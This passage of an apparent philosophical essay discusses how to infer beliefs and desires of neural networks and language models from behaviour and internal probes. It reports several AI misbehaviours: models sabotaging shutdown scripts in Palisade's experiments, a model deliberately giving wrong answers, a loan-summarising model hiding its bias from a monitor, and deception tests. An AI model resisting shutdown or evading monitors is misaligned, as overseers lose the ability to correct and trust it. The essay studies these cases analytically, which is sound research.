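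The second drug fixes blood pressure at 1, a value that 40% of patients have naturally. The formula gives 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 for treatment 1 against treatment 0, and 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8 for treatment 0 against treatment 1. Neither number is positive, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. She knows only that the expected utility of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, in the system's own model, lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

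The full theorem also covers systems that learn some facts *c* about a patient before they decide:

E(Y | a, c, z) × P(c, z | a) / [P(c, z | a) + 1 − P(z | a)] − [E(Y | b, c, z) × P(c, z | b) + 1 − P(z | b)] / [P(c, z | b) + 1 − P(z | b)] > 0

Each denominator is the largest share of patients for whom *c* might be true once the intervention has fixed *z*. If the system learns nothing in advance, both denominators are 1 and the simpler formula applies.

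Prediction is easier when the new situation was common in training. If 90% of patients naturally had a blood pressure of 1, and all of them did well with treatment 1 and none with treatment 0, the formula would give 0.9 − (0 + 0.1) = 0.8. The observer could then rule out treatment 0. Observing the system in more environments also helps. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much training data she has.

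All these calculations take the system's utility as known. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has developed its own idea of health and maximises that instead of the measured outcome. If we know nothing about how the two are related, the difference in expected utility could be anything from −1 to 1. If we know that the system's own standard is met at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the range is −0.64 to 0.82, still wider than before. So a system that gives treatment 0 to patients on the second drug may have model B and want them to recover, or it may have model A and want something else.

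### Wrong beliefs and unfamiliar concepts

We can say what is false about Model B in terms of treatments and blood pressure. But a network might also divide up the world in ways we have no words for. The frog that cares only about its eggs treats a very salty pool and a nearly fresh one alike without falsely believing that they are equally salty. Its beliefs are about something like suitability for eggs, not salt, and they may all be true. Likewise, if a CoinRun network's concept of a coin covers only objects beside the end wall, the network makes no mistake when it runs past a coin elsewhere.

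The best-studied example of an unexpected concept comes from Othello, a board game in which players place black or white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a row. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any information about the board or the rules. The researchers looked for a representation of the board using probes, small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from the network's internal activations. Complex probes could classify each square as black, white or empty, but the simplest kind, linear probes, did much worse.

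The linear probes did badly because they were trained to detect the wrong categories. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" is the colour of the player whose turn it is. Probe accuracy rose from about 75% to over 99%. The researchers then altered the network's activations to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". Checked against the altered board, the network's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change to the activations.

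Later work supports the finding. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retested the original network and found that linear probes were 74.5% accurate when discs were labelled by colour and 98.6% accurate when they were labelled "mine" and "theirs". The probes captured 92% of the possible improvement over guessing the board without working out which discs had flipped. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models learned the board layout and developed similar features.

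The network's concepts were unexpected but easy to translate, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into black or white. Nayebi gives some reason to expect that other networks' concepts can be translated too. He proves that, under further assumptions, any two nearly perfect agents for the same set of tasks must share the distinctions that affect their decisions, even if they encode them differently. A person and a network that have both mastered Othello should therefore have some concepts in common. The result is less useful for interpreting a network whose tasks no human can do.

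Even in Othello, the board may not explain all of the network's moves. Nanda and colleagues found that near the end of a game, the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. They suggest it may also use simpler rules at that stage, when most empty squares are legal moves.

### What the training data would lead a learner to believe

To apply the principle of humanity to the Othello network, an interpreter would have to imagine herself in its position, knowing only a vast number of lists made up of 60 meaningless symbols. She might never think of a board, let alone of "mine" and "yours". She could more practically ask what the training data would lead a learner to believe, whether or not the data are accurate.

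This substitute works best when the data are consistently false. Suppose a company trains a network on texts that all describe a poisonous plant as a headache cure, and the network recommends the plant to a user. An interpreter who assumes the network is right about the plant will conclude that it wants to poison people, while one who has read the texts will conclude that it believes the plant is a cure and may well want to help. The second explanation is much more plausible, unless the network had other evidence that the plant was dangerous.

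This does depend on the network not detecting the falsehoods by itself. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training networks on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The test measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that a network gave to it and the possible errors. A network that merely copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution a 50% share. When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment gave it 59.0%. When the errors all followed one false rule for each type of problem, networks of every size gave it between 43.5% and 48.8%, and nearer 50% when the two solutions were equally long.

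So the networks learned no preference for the truth when the falsehoods were systematic, even though half of their solutions were correct. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each solution. Under that rule, the largest network gave the correct answer 55.6% of the time. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The networks were small by current standards, and a large model trained on a lot of other mathematics might detect that the rule is false.

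But researchers can also train a model that already knows the facts to act on false ones. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on many examples to accept any statement inside a special tag. On simple questions about false statements not used in that training, the original model answered as if they were true 9% of the time, compared with 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The trained model might only have been playing along, but an internal measure that normally responds to known falsehoods stayed near zero. Such measures are not conclusive. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

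The substitute's main weakness is that different learners can draw different conclusions from the same data. A perfectly rational learner with the medical data would remain undecided between models A and B, but a trained network may behave as if one of them were true. To find out which, the interpreter needs to know what this kind of network tends to learn, and she can learn that from experiments like Krestnikov's only for cases similar to those they tested. As with the CoinRun levels, the data also give her no comparable guide to the network's desires.

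An interpreter who knows what a network's training data would teach it may still not know how to describe what it believes. Suppose a network learned only from texts in which the names "Paris" and "Tokyo" were swapped, and it now says the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo. It may have a false belief about Tokyo, or a true belief about Paris, which it calls "Tokyo". If a customer asks for a flight to the Eiffel Tower and the network uses an ordinary booking system, it will book a flight to Japan. Its mistake is either about where the tower is or about what "Tokyo" means in the booking system. In both cases, the booking is no evidence that the network wanted to send the customer to the wrong city.

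## Reading beliefs and desires from what language models say and do

An interpreter can ask a language model where the Eiffel Tower is or what it wants, which she cannot do with the CoinRun network. But developers first train these models to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing, so a model might say it wants to help simply because people often write such things. Philosophers disagree about whether these models have beliefs or desires at all, and researchers who assume they do still find it difficult to say which ones.

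### Libraries and speakers

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or desires of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend this view up to a point. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopied page refers to the poet because whoever wrote the original used it for him, even if someone started the copier by accident. They argue that new sentences can get their meaning from people in a similar way. A program that swaps names at random might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful because the names and the grammar both come from people.

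New names are harder to explain as copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and describe their life. It described a "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Starlight seems to be Robespierre. If nobody had used that name for him before, the model can't have copied the reference from its training data. On a standard theory, a speaker who introduces a name must intend it to refer to someone, and only something with beliefs and desires can intend anything.

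Those who think models have no intentions could say that the name gets its reference from some human's intention instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people:

- **The raters who scored the model's answers during training.** Models that never had such training also write text that seems meaningful, and Lederman and Mahowald expect that they could do this task well enough.
- **The developers.** One team might build a model for conversation and another might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first model's names referred to anything.
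- **The user.** A random text generator could produce the same prompt by chance, and the model's answer would still seem to be about Robespierre.
- **The readers.** Suppose a frog croaks only on nights before rain, and its croak sounds like "rain". Listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the croak is not an English word.

They think the appeal to readers is the most promising of these and don't claim to have refuted it. They have some sympathy for the view that the invented names refer to nothing. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) denies that meaning requires such intentions, and holds that chatbots' text is meaningful even though chatbots may well lack the desires and intentions that people express in speech. The invented names are therefore modest evidence that models have attitudes, but they don't show which attitudes models have. A model could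 intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre because it wants to help the user, or because it wants a high score.

Lederman and Mahowald's other argument depends on interpretationism. They judge an attribution by how accurate its predictions are, how many circumstances they cover and how easy they are to work out. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks it to describe Lu. It may answer that Lu teaches students and reads French. We could in principle predict this answer from the billions of numbers in the network, but it is far easier to predict it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor. Attributing beliefs can be useful even when the model makes things up. If it invents a job for Lu at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge.

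This works better for beliefs than for desires. A model would give the same answers about Lu whether it wanted to inform the user, win the user's approval or continue the text plausibly.

### From a full set of attitudes to a single desire

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the most generous view, that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires, intentions and plans much as people do. They start from the everyday observation that it understands and answers questions. Answering is an action, they argue, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly also knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs. They argue that mistakes and strange behaviour do not count against this, because children invent facts and walk away from conversations, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

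A critic could reply that a ticket machine also "answers" when someone asks it for a fare, in a sense that requires no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever would say that we do not inspect people's brains before deciding that they have understood us, so we should not demand more of a model. This reply is fair for a system that can discuss and correct its answers. But their argument establishes only that the system has some goals. If ChatGPT answers a question on purpose, it has a goal in answering, but we cannot work out what that goal is from the links between attitudes alone.

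Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up that question in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), also from an interpretationist starting point. Frankish (2024) gives a much more restrictive answer in *What are large language models doing?*. He asked ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married, and it named Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where an admirer called Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author married. All the answers fitted Berdychiv, although in another trial ChatGPT said Paris. Frankish thinks that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and that millions of other beliefs have the same support.

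Frankish allows a language model only one basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. The player receives text and must reply as a cooperative human speaker would, with answers that are informative, true, relevant and clear. Frankish follows Dennett's rule that we should attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need each other's cooperation, so they want to inform, warn and persuade. A language model has no needs that informing anyone would serve. Similarly, a chess computer doesn't play for company or excitement, and the simplest desire that explains its moves is a desire to play chess. Frankish concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt": they have many beliefs and almost no desires.

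Frankish admits that a desire to play the chat game might also explain everything that people say. He attributes more desires to people because their speech is connected to everything else they do. This was a reasonable contrast for a chatbot that only produced text, but models now edit files, run programs and use websites. He could extend the game to include these actions, but a desire to play a game is sometimes too vague to predict anything from. If we know only that the CoinRun network wants to play CoinRun, we don't know whether it will go to the coin or the wall.

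In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think there is strong evidence that models represent the world internally, but leave open whether models are disposed to act in the stable ways that beliefs and desires require. One piece of evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and a second player either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. In a study they cite, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the second player if it had already played as the first. Better evidence comes from coding agents, which break a large job into steps, test their work and change the plan when something fails.

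Goldstein and Levinstein also give reasons for doubt. Users set an agent's goals, each session usually starts without any memory of earlier ones, and the dispositions that training instils may be shallow and depend on the wording of the prompt. They consider the last problem the most serious and suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to write poetry and another wants to win at chess. Or a single agent might want to please its users, and say different things to different people without believing them all.

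These replies attribute different beliefs to explain the same words. Suppose a model tells one user that a poem is excellent and another that it is dull. If the first reply is right, two agents may each have said what they believed, but if the second is right, one agent has lied at least once. To find out what the model thinks of the poem, an interpreter would first have to decide whether the model wants to please its users.

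### Speech, role-play and beliefs that change with the prompt

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda encountered this problem while looking for ways to detect deception. In their triad of belief, desire and action, an observer of an animal knows its actions and roughly what it wants, but an observer of a language model has only the actions. Training rewarded the model for reducing its errors in predicting text, but Smith and colleagues compare saying that the model wants this to saying that animals want to spread their genes. Evolution selected for spreading genes, but animals don't think about it.

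A language model's actions are also less informative than an animal's. Often the best evidence that a person is lying is that her actions contradict her words. A chatbot that only talks can contradict itself, but an observer can't tell from the contradiction which statement it believes. Changing the prompt can also change a model's beliefs, or lead it to play a character that has its own beliefs and desires.

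One of their examples is a test from MASK, a collection of prompts for measuring honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, which counts as dishonest under the test's rules. But it also described its own rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. It may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

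To check this, Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. Most of the models found most of the MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked to guess the job of whoever wrote a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often named an AI researcher or engineer for MASK prompts but seldom for real ones. This suggests that it can recognise a test, though the question itself may have made it suspicious. The same doubt applies to a widely used test in which a model plays a trading bot, makes an illegal trade and denies it to its manager, since the model may not think there is a manager to deceive.

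Prompts can also seem to change what a model believes about itself. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by a different company. It said it was Qwen, and ordinary questioning rarely got it to say otherwise. If it still believed it was Gemini, it was lying, but Smith and colleagues think the prompt more likely changed its belief. The effect was different when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, so they doubt the model was just obeying an instruction to stay in character. With the MASK prompts, telling the model it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

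The difference between the two cases is good evidence that the Qwen prompt did more than start a game. But a determined liar would also keep claiming to be Qwen under questioning. We discount lying because Gemini has no obvious reason to hide its identity, but that is an assumption about what it wants.

In another case, the interpretation also depends on the model's competence. Researchers told Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses would help the user build a weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Someone who is trying to deceive doesn't usually announce it. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to combine a refusal with the instruction to give a letter. They also mention that it might have wanted to deceive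 the user but been unable to avoid adding a disclaimer.

A system can deceive someone without having any belief about that person. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. They raise the same possibility for a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of criticising certain people without having any belief about the monitor.

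Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Smith and colleagues accept an explicit plan to deceive in this reasoning as good evidence of deception in current models. They warn that written reasoning does not always reflect what produced the answer, so the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty. They recommend changing a model's circumstances in ways that should alter its beliefs and observing how its actions change. They also suggest studying models that act as well as talk.

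### Models that interfere with being shut down

Shutdown experiments meet both conditions. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of easy maths problems and control of a computer through typed commands. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown or first disable the script that would trigger it.

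OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still did so in 7 of 100. With that instruction, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the script in 12 runs and its o4-mini in 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet interfered in 3 runs without the instruction and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9, but neither interfered with the instruction in place.

Many people took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. But at least three combinations of belief and desire would lead a model to disable the script. A *survivor* wants to keep running. A *finisher* wants to complete the problems, whatever anyone tells it. A *misreader* wants to do what the user asks, but believes that the user cares more about the problems than about the shutdown. They would behave differently in other circumstances:

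| | If told clearly that the shutdown comes first | If asked to shut down with no task to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Survivor | resists | resists |
| Finisher | resists | complies |
| Misreader | complies | complies |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, tried both variations in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They had read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's experiment and found that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to its main task. The original prompt told models to keep going until they had finished the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda added that allowing the shutdown came first, even if this left problems unsolved, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped interfering. When the researchers removed the problems and asked the models to shut themselves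 down immediately, the models always complied.

The clearer instruction tells a model what the user wants, but it doesn't make shutdown any less final. It should therefore change the behaviour of a model that had misread the user, while a model that wants to survive would have as much reason to resist as before. Palisade's own figures for o3 also support misreading, since asking a model to accept shutdown would not obviously weaken a desire to survive. Misreading is the best of the three explanations for these models and prompts.

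The models may still have wanted to keep running. A model that wanted both to survive and to obey might resist when its orders were ambiguous and comply when they were clear. A model that wanted to survive might also comply because it suspected a test and wanted to avoid being retrained. And if a prompt can give a model its goals, the clearer instruction may have changed what the model wanted as well as what it believed about the user. The results do count against a desire to survive strong enough to override a clear instruction.

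*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) continued Palisade's work with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Clearer and stronger instructions generally reduced the rate, as one would expect if the models had been misreading them. But the models were more likely to interfere when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's messages. Developers usually train models to give the system prompt priority, so models that were only misreading the instruction should have interfered less when it was there.

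In October 2025, after revising the experiment to remove ambiguities, Palisade reported that Grok 4 and o3 still sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, and that it had no clear explanation. It has suggested that training on maths and programming problems may reward models for getting around obstacles more than for following instructions exactly. Such training would make them more like agents that want to finish the task, or give them a habit of removing obstacles that involves no view about shutdown.

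Palisade also found that models resisted more often when told that they would never run again after the shutdown. This warning changes what a model believes about the consequences of shutdown but not its task. A model that wants to survive should therefore resist more, while one that only wants to finish its task or has misread its instructions has no reason to. The increase in resistance is thus the best evidence in these studies for a desire to survive. But the warning also resembles a line from a story about a machine fighting for its life, and a model that had slipped into such a role would resist more too.

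An experimenter could separate some of the explanations for why a model interferes with its shutdown by telling it that another system will solve the remaining problems afterward. A model that only wants the problems solved would then have no reason to interfere, while one that wants to keep running would have as much reason as before. The experimenter would need to check that the model believed her, and the test probably wouldn't distinguish a model that wants to keep running from one playing the role of a threatened machine.

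## Whether looking inside a network settles what it believes and wants

An engineer who can't tell from a model's behaviour whether it wants to keep running can look inside it. She can read every weight (a number adjusted during training) and every activation (a number the network computes while processing an input). Lewis allowed his interpreter this kind of evidence about Karl, while Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour and its circumstances. Nobody could collect all the facts Lewis allowed about a person, but developers already have most of them for a neural network.

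### From computational facts to a log of attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) calls the task of working out a network's attitudes computational interpretation. The interpreter uses the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its environment. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because a network in which the concept of war is active might believe that a war has begun, or might want one.

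Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes over time. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. No log could be complete, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He therefore suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most important ones.

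To write such a log, the interpreter needs to know what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another. Chalmers finds two main answers in the philosophical literature, information and use. A state carries information about cats if it tends to occur when cats are around, at least in conditions like those of training. Its use is its effect on later processing and behaviour. If strengthening a state makes a model talk about cats or look for them, the state probably represents cats. Information works better for things a system perceives than for abstract matters such as democracy, and use often fits several interpretations, so many theories combine the two.

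Probes, like those that read the board from the Othello network, look for information in a network's internal states, while other methods test how the network uses those states. In one experiment Chalmers describes, researchers found the part of a language model that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They altered that part so that the model produced "Rome" instead, and it then also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the researchers may have changed something narrower than a belief.

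Goals are harder to read than beliefs. Researchers train a probe for the Othello board on examples labelled with the true state of the board. A probe for goals would need examples labelled with the network's goals, which are what the researchers are trying to find out. Chalmers says that probing does not obviously extend to goals without independent information about them.

An engineer who reads a network's beliefs first may still be unable to work out its desires from its actions. Suppose a probe shows that the agent at the two doors has a credence of 0.9 that the food is on the left, and the agent opens the left door. This rules out the food-avoider but not the bungler, which has the same credence but dislikes food and chooses badly. The engineer also needs to know that the probe measured a belief.

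### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what we decode from the state is mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs are consistent, extend to combinations such as "*A* and *B*", and stay the same when only the wording changes.
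- *Uniformity*: the same method of decoding works across subjects, for example for both cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model uses the state in the way one uses a belief to decide what to output.

Herrmann and Levinstein connect accuracy with the principle of charity. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training data, as Lewis's version of charity would suggest. They chose accuracy because truth is easier to test than reasonableness, and true beliefs better explain a model's success. They accept that reasonableness might be the better standard for models trained on artificial data.

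Accuracy alone is not enough, because other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of examples. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate once the test included statements with "not". Coherence doesn't solve this either, since what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth. The pattern of activations that separates true from false statements can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

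Testing the condition of use involves an assumption about what the model wants. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, a user who doesn't want to get wet in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers find the state that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it used the state as a belief, but only on the assumption that the model is trying to keep the user dry. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a model that wants to tell the truth and one that wants to deceive will both do better with more true beliefs, but will behave quite differently.

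Suppose a model calls a statement true when an internal number is high and false when it is low. The number might stand for truth in an honest model, or for falsehood in a model that always lies. If researchers lower the number, the answer changes to "false" in either case, so the experiment cannot distinguish an honest model from a lying one.

Knowing which statements are true can break the tie. If the number is high for true statements, then on the second interpretation the model is wrong about nearly everything and lies about nearly everything, and so ends up telling the truth. We dismiss this interpretation because we assume that the model is mostly right. So even after looking inside the network, the interpreter still needs charity to decide which way round to read the number.

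### Several algorithms in one network

Evidence about use also depends on how researchers match internal states to the steps of an algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to report whether exactly one of two inputs was on. Several algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is on and that not both are, while another checks whether the first is on and the second off, or the reverse.

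The network was small enough for the researchers to search every group of units. They tested two candidate algorithms by replacing a group's activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. An interpreter's choice of algorithm could therefore affect whether she says the network ever represents that at least one input is on.

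Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If researchers may use any function, however complicated, to translate activations into the steps of an algorithm, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions, one of which is that different inputs still produce different activations. In an experiment, language models with random weights perfectly matched an algorithm for a simple grammatical task, even though the models could not do the task.

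Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear translations, which are little more than weighted sums. But they then have to assume that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that some networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues found that a simpler translation was enough as training progressed. This is a reason to take simple translations more seriously, but it does not establish how complicated an acceptable translation can be.

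### Believing and accepting

A state might meet all four conditions and still not be a belief. A defence lawyer can treat her client's innocence as settled throughout a trial without believing in it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that accepted claims also guide action, apply across subjects and have to be fairly coherent. In their account, beliefs differ because they respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas acceptance varies with the practical stakes. They argue that current probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that designing examples to train a better probe is itself a research problem.

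Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should start by observing behaviour in many contexts, varying the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They compare this to research on electric fish. Scientists had applied electrical signals to the whole fish, but when they watched the fish hunt, they learned that signals from prey reach much less of the body. Using signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede also cite a study in which language models expressed different opinions and made different choices after reading about or debating a topic, which is useful to know whether or not the models have beliefs.

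Researchers can best answer this objection by varying the context while looking inside the model. If they keep the evidence fixed and raise the stakes, a probe's reading should stay the same for a belief and may change for an acceptance. Behaviour alone is less informative here, because the stakes also affect what a believer does. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that a file is a duplicate, and deleting a duplicate has a utility of 1 because it saves space. If deleting an original has a utility of −1, the expected utility of deletion is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, so the model deletes the file. If deleting an original has a utility of −20, the expected utility is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the model keeps the file even though its credence is still 0.9.

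A model that accepts that the file is a duplicate only when little is at stake would make the same two choices. A probe that read 0.9 both times would favour belief over acceptance, but researchers would need behavioural evidence that the probe was measuring the model's confidence. Friedman and Duede could agree, since they don't reject work on internal mechanisms and claim only that it isn't most of the explanation. Their argument against relying on probes alone is strong, but it gives no reason to expect behaviour alone to identify beliefs better.

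### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of evidence in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with public weights, found its way through square grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, the goal and the model's position. The model reasoned in words and then moved one square up, down, left or right.

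The researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations just before it began to reason. Together, the predictions form a map of the grid as the model supposedly represents it. On grids 11 squares wide, a small neural network used as a probe got 75.7% of squares right, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The maps placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, but missed many walls.

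Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's mistakes made sense on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. This is the kind of inference the engineer hoped to make, from a known belief and a known action to a desire.

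The figure is weaker evidence than it seems. If the goal is diagonally across open ground, two of the four moves are equally good, so a mistaken move can easily fit an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map. Depending on grid size, 61.1% to 86.6% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the real grid, so the model must often have had information that the probe missed. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to fit.

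The researchers also tried to change the model's moves by replacing its activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs, even at the points where the probes had decoded the map. Replacing them in all layers did change it. The maps are moderately accurate, but there is little evidence that the model uses the particular activations the researchers decoded them from.

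In other grids, the researchers added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third type of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs.

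The model may want keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it has learned to associate them with progress in games, and that this association conflicts with the goal in the prompt. Or it may believe that it needs the key. The prompt explained how keys and doors work and told the model that it had to pick up the key before it could open a door. If the model failed to notice that there was no door, it might go for the key without caring about keys at all. In the grids with two routes, a slight suspicion that the key might be useful would be enough to make the model pick it up, because doing so had no downside.

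The map probes can't distinguish between these explanations, since they had categories for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal, but none for keys or doors. A probe for whether the model thinks a door blocks its way would help. If it showed that the model knew there was no door, the researchers could rule out one false belief, though the model might still think keys earn points. They could also tell the model that the key is useless, since a model that wanted keys for their own sake would have as much reason as before to collect them.

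The bias may be fairly small. In the grids without a door, the model chose an optimal move 97.2% of the time, so the 75% is a share of only a few moves. In open space, about half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given square.

### The belief–action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated both beliefs and values for the same model. They analysed 200 trajectories (3,194 decisions) through a grid nine squares wide with a key and a locked door. A state *s* is the agent's position, whether it has the key, and whether the door is open. Probes gave a probability *q*(*s*) for each state, which serves as the agent's credence.

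To estimate what the agent wants, Okcu and colleagues gave each state a value *g*, calculated as a weighted sum of activations. They chose the weights to fit the model's actual moves, on the assumption that it makes each move *a* with probability

P(a in state s) = exp(g(result of a in s)) / Σ exp(g(result of b in s))

where the sum runs over all four moves *b*. The agent is thus more likely to make a move if it leads to a more valuable state, but it sometimes makes others. The belief–action gap is the expected value the agent gives up by making move *a* instead of the best move given its beliefs:

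gap = max over b of [Σ q(s) × g(result of b in s)] − Σ q(s) × g(result of a in s)

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 that it is in one square and 0.2 that it is in another. Moving up would lead to a state worth 3 from the first square and 0 from the second, so its expected value is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. Moving right would lead to a state worth 1 from either square. If the agent moves right, the gap between the two expected values is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4.

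Okcu and colleagues found that the average gap was 0.467 for moves the model made directly from the prompt and 0.268 for moves it made after reasoning. But the decoded beliefs became less precise after reasoning. On states the probes had not been trained on, their accuracy in identifying the agent's exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without giving the agent a more precise picture of its surroundings. If so, reasoning changed how well the model acts on its beliefs, separately from any change in the beliefs themselves.

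This conclusion depends on the estimated values, which are not very reliable. The value model predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues caution against comparing the two percentages directly, because the moves made without reasoning were spread much less evenly across the four directions. A large gap could mean that the model acted against its own values, or that the researchers estimated those values badly.

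The method also assumes the rationality it is supposed to measure. It infers the model's values by assuming that the model tends to make the moves it values more, then uses those values to judge how well the model chooses. It can therefore detect occasional lapses, but not an agent that tends to choose what it values least.

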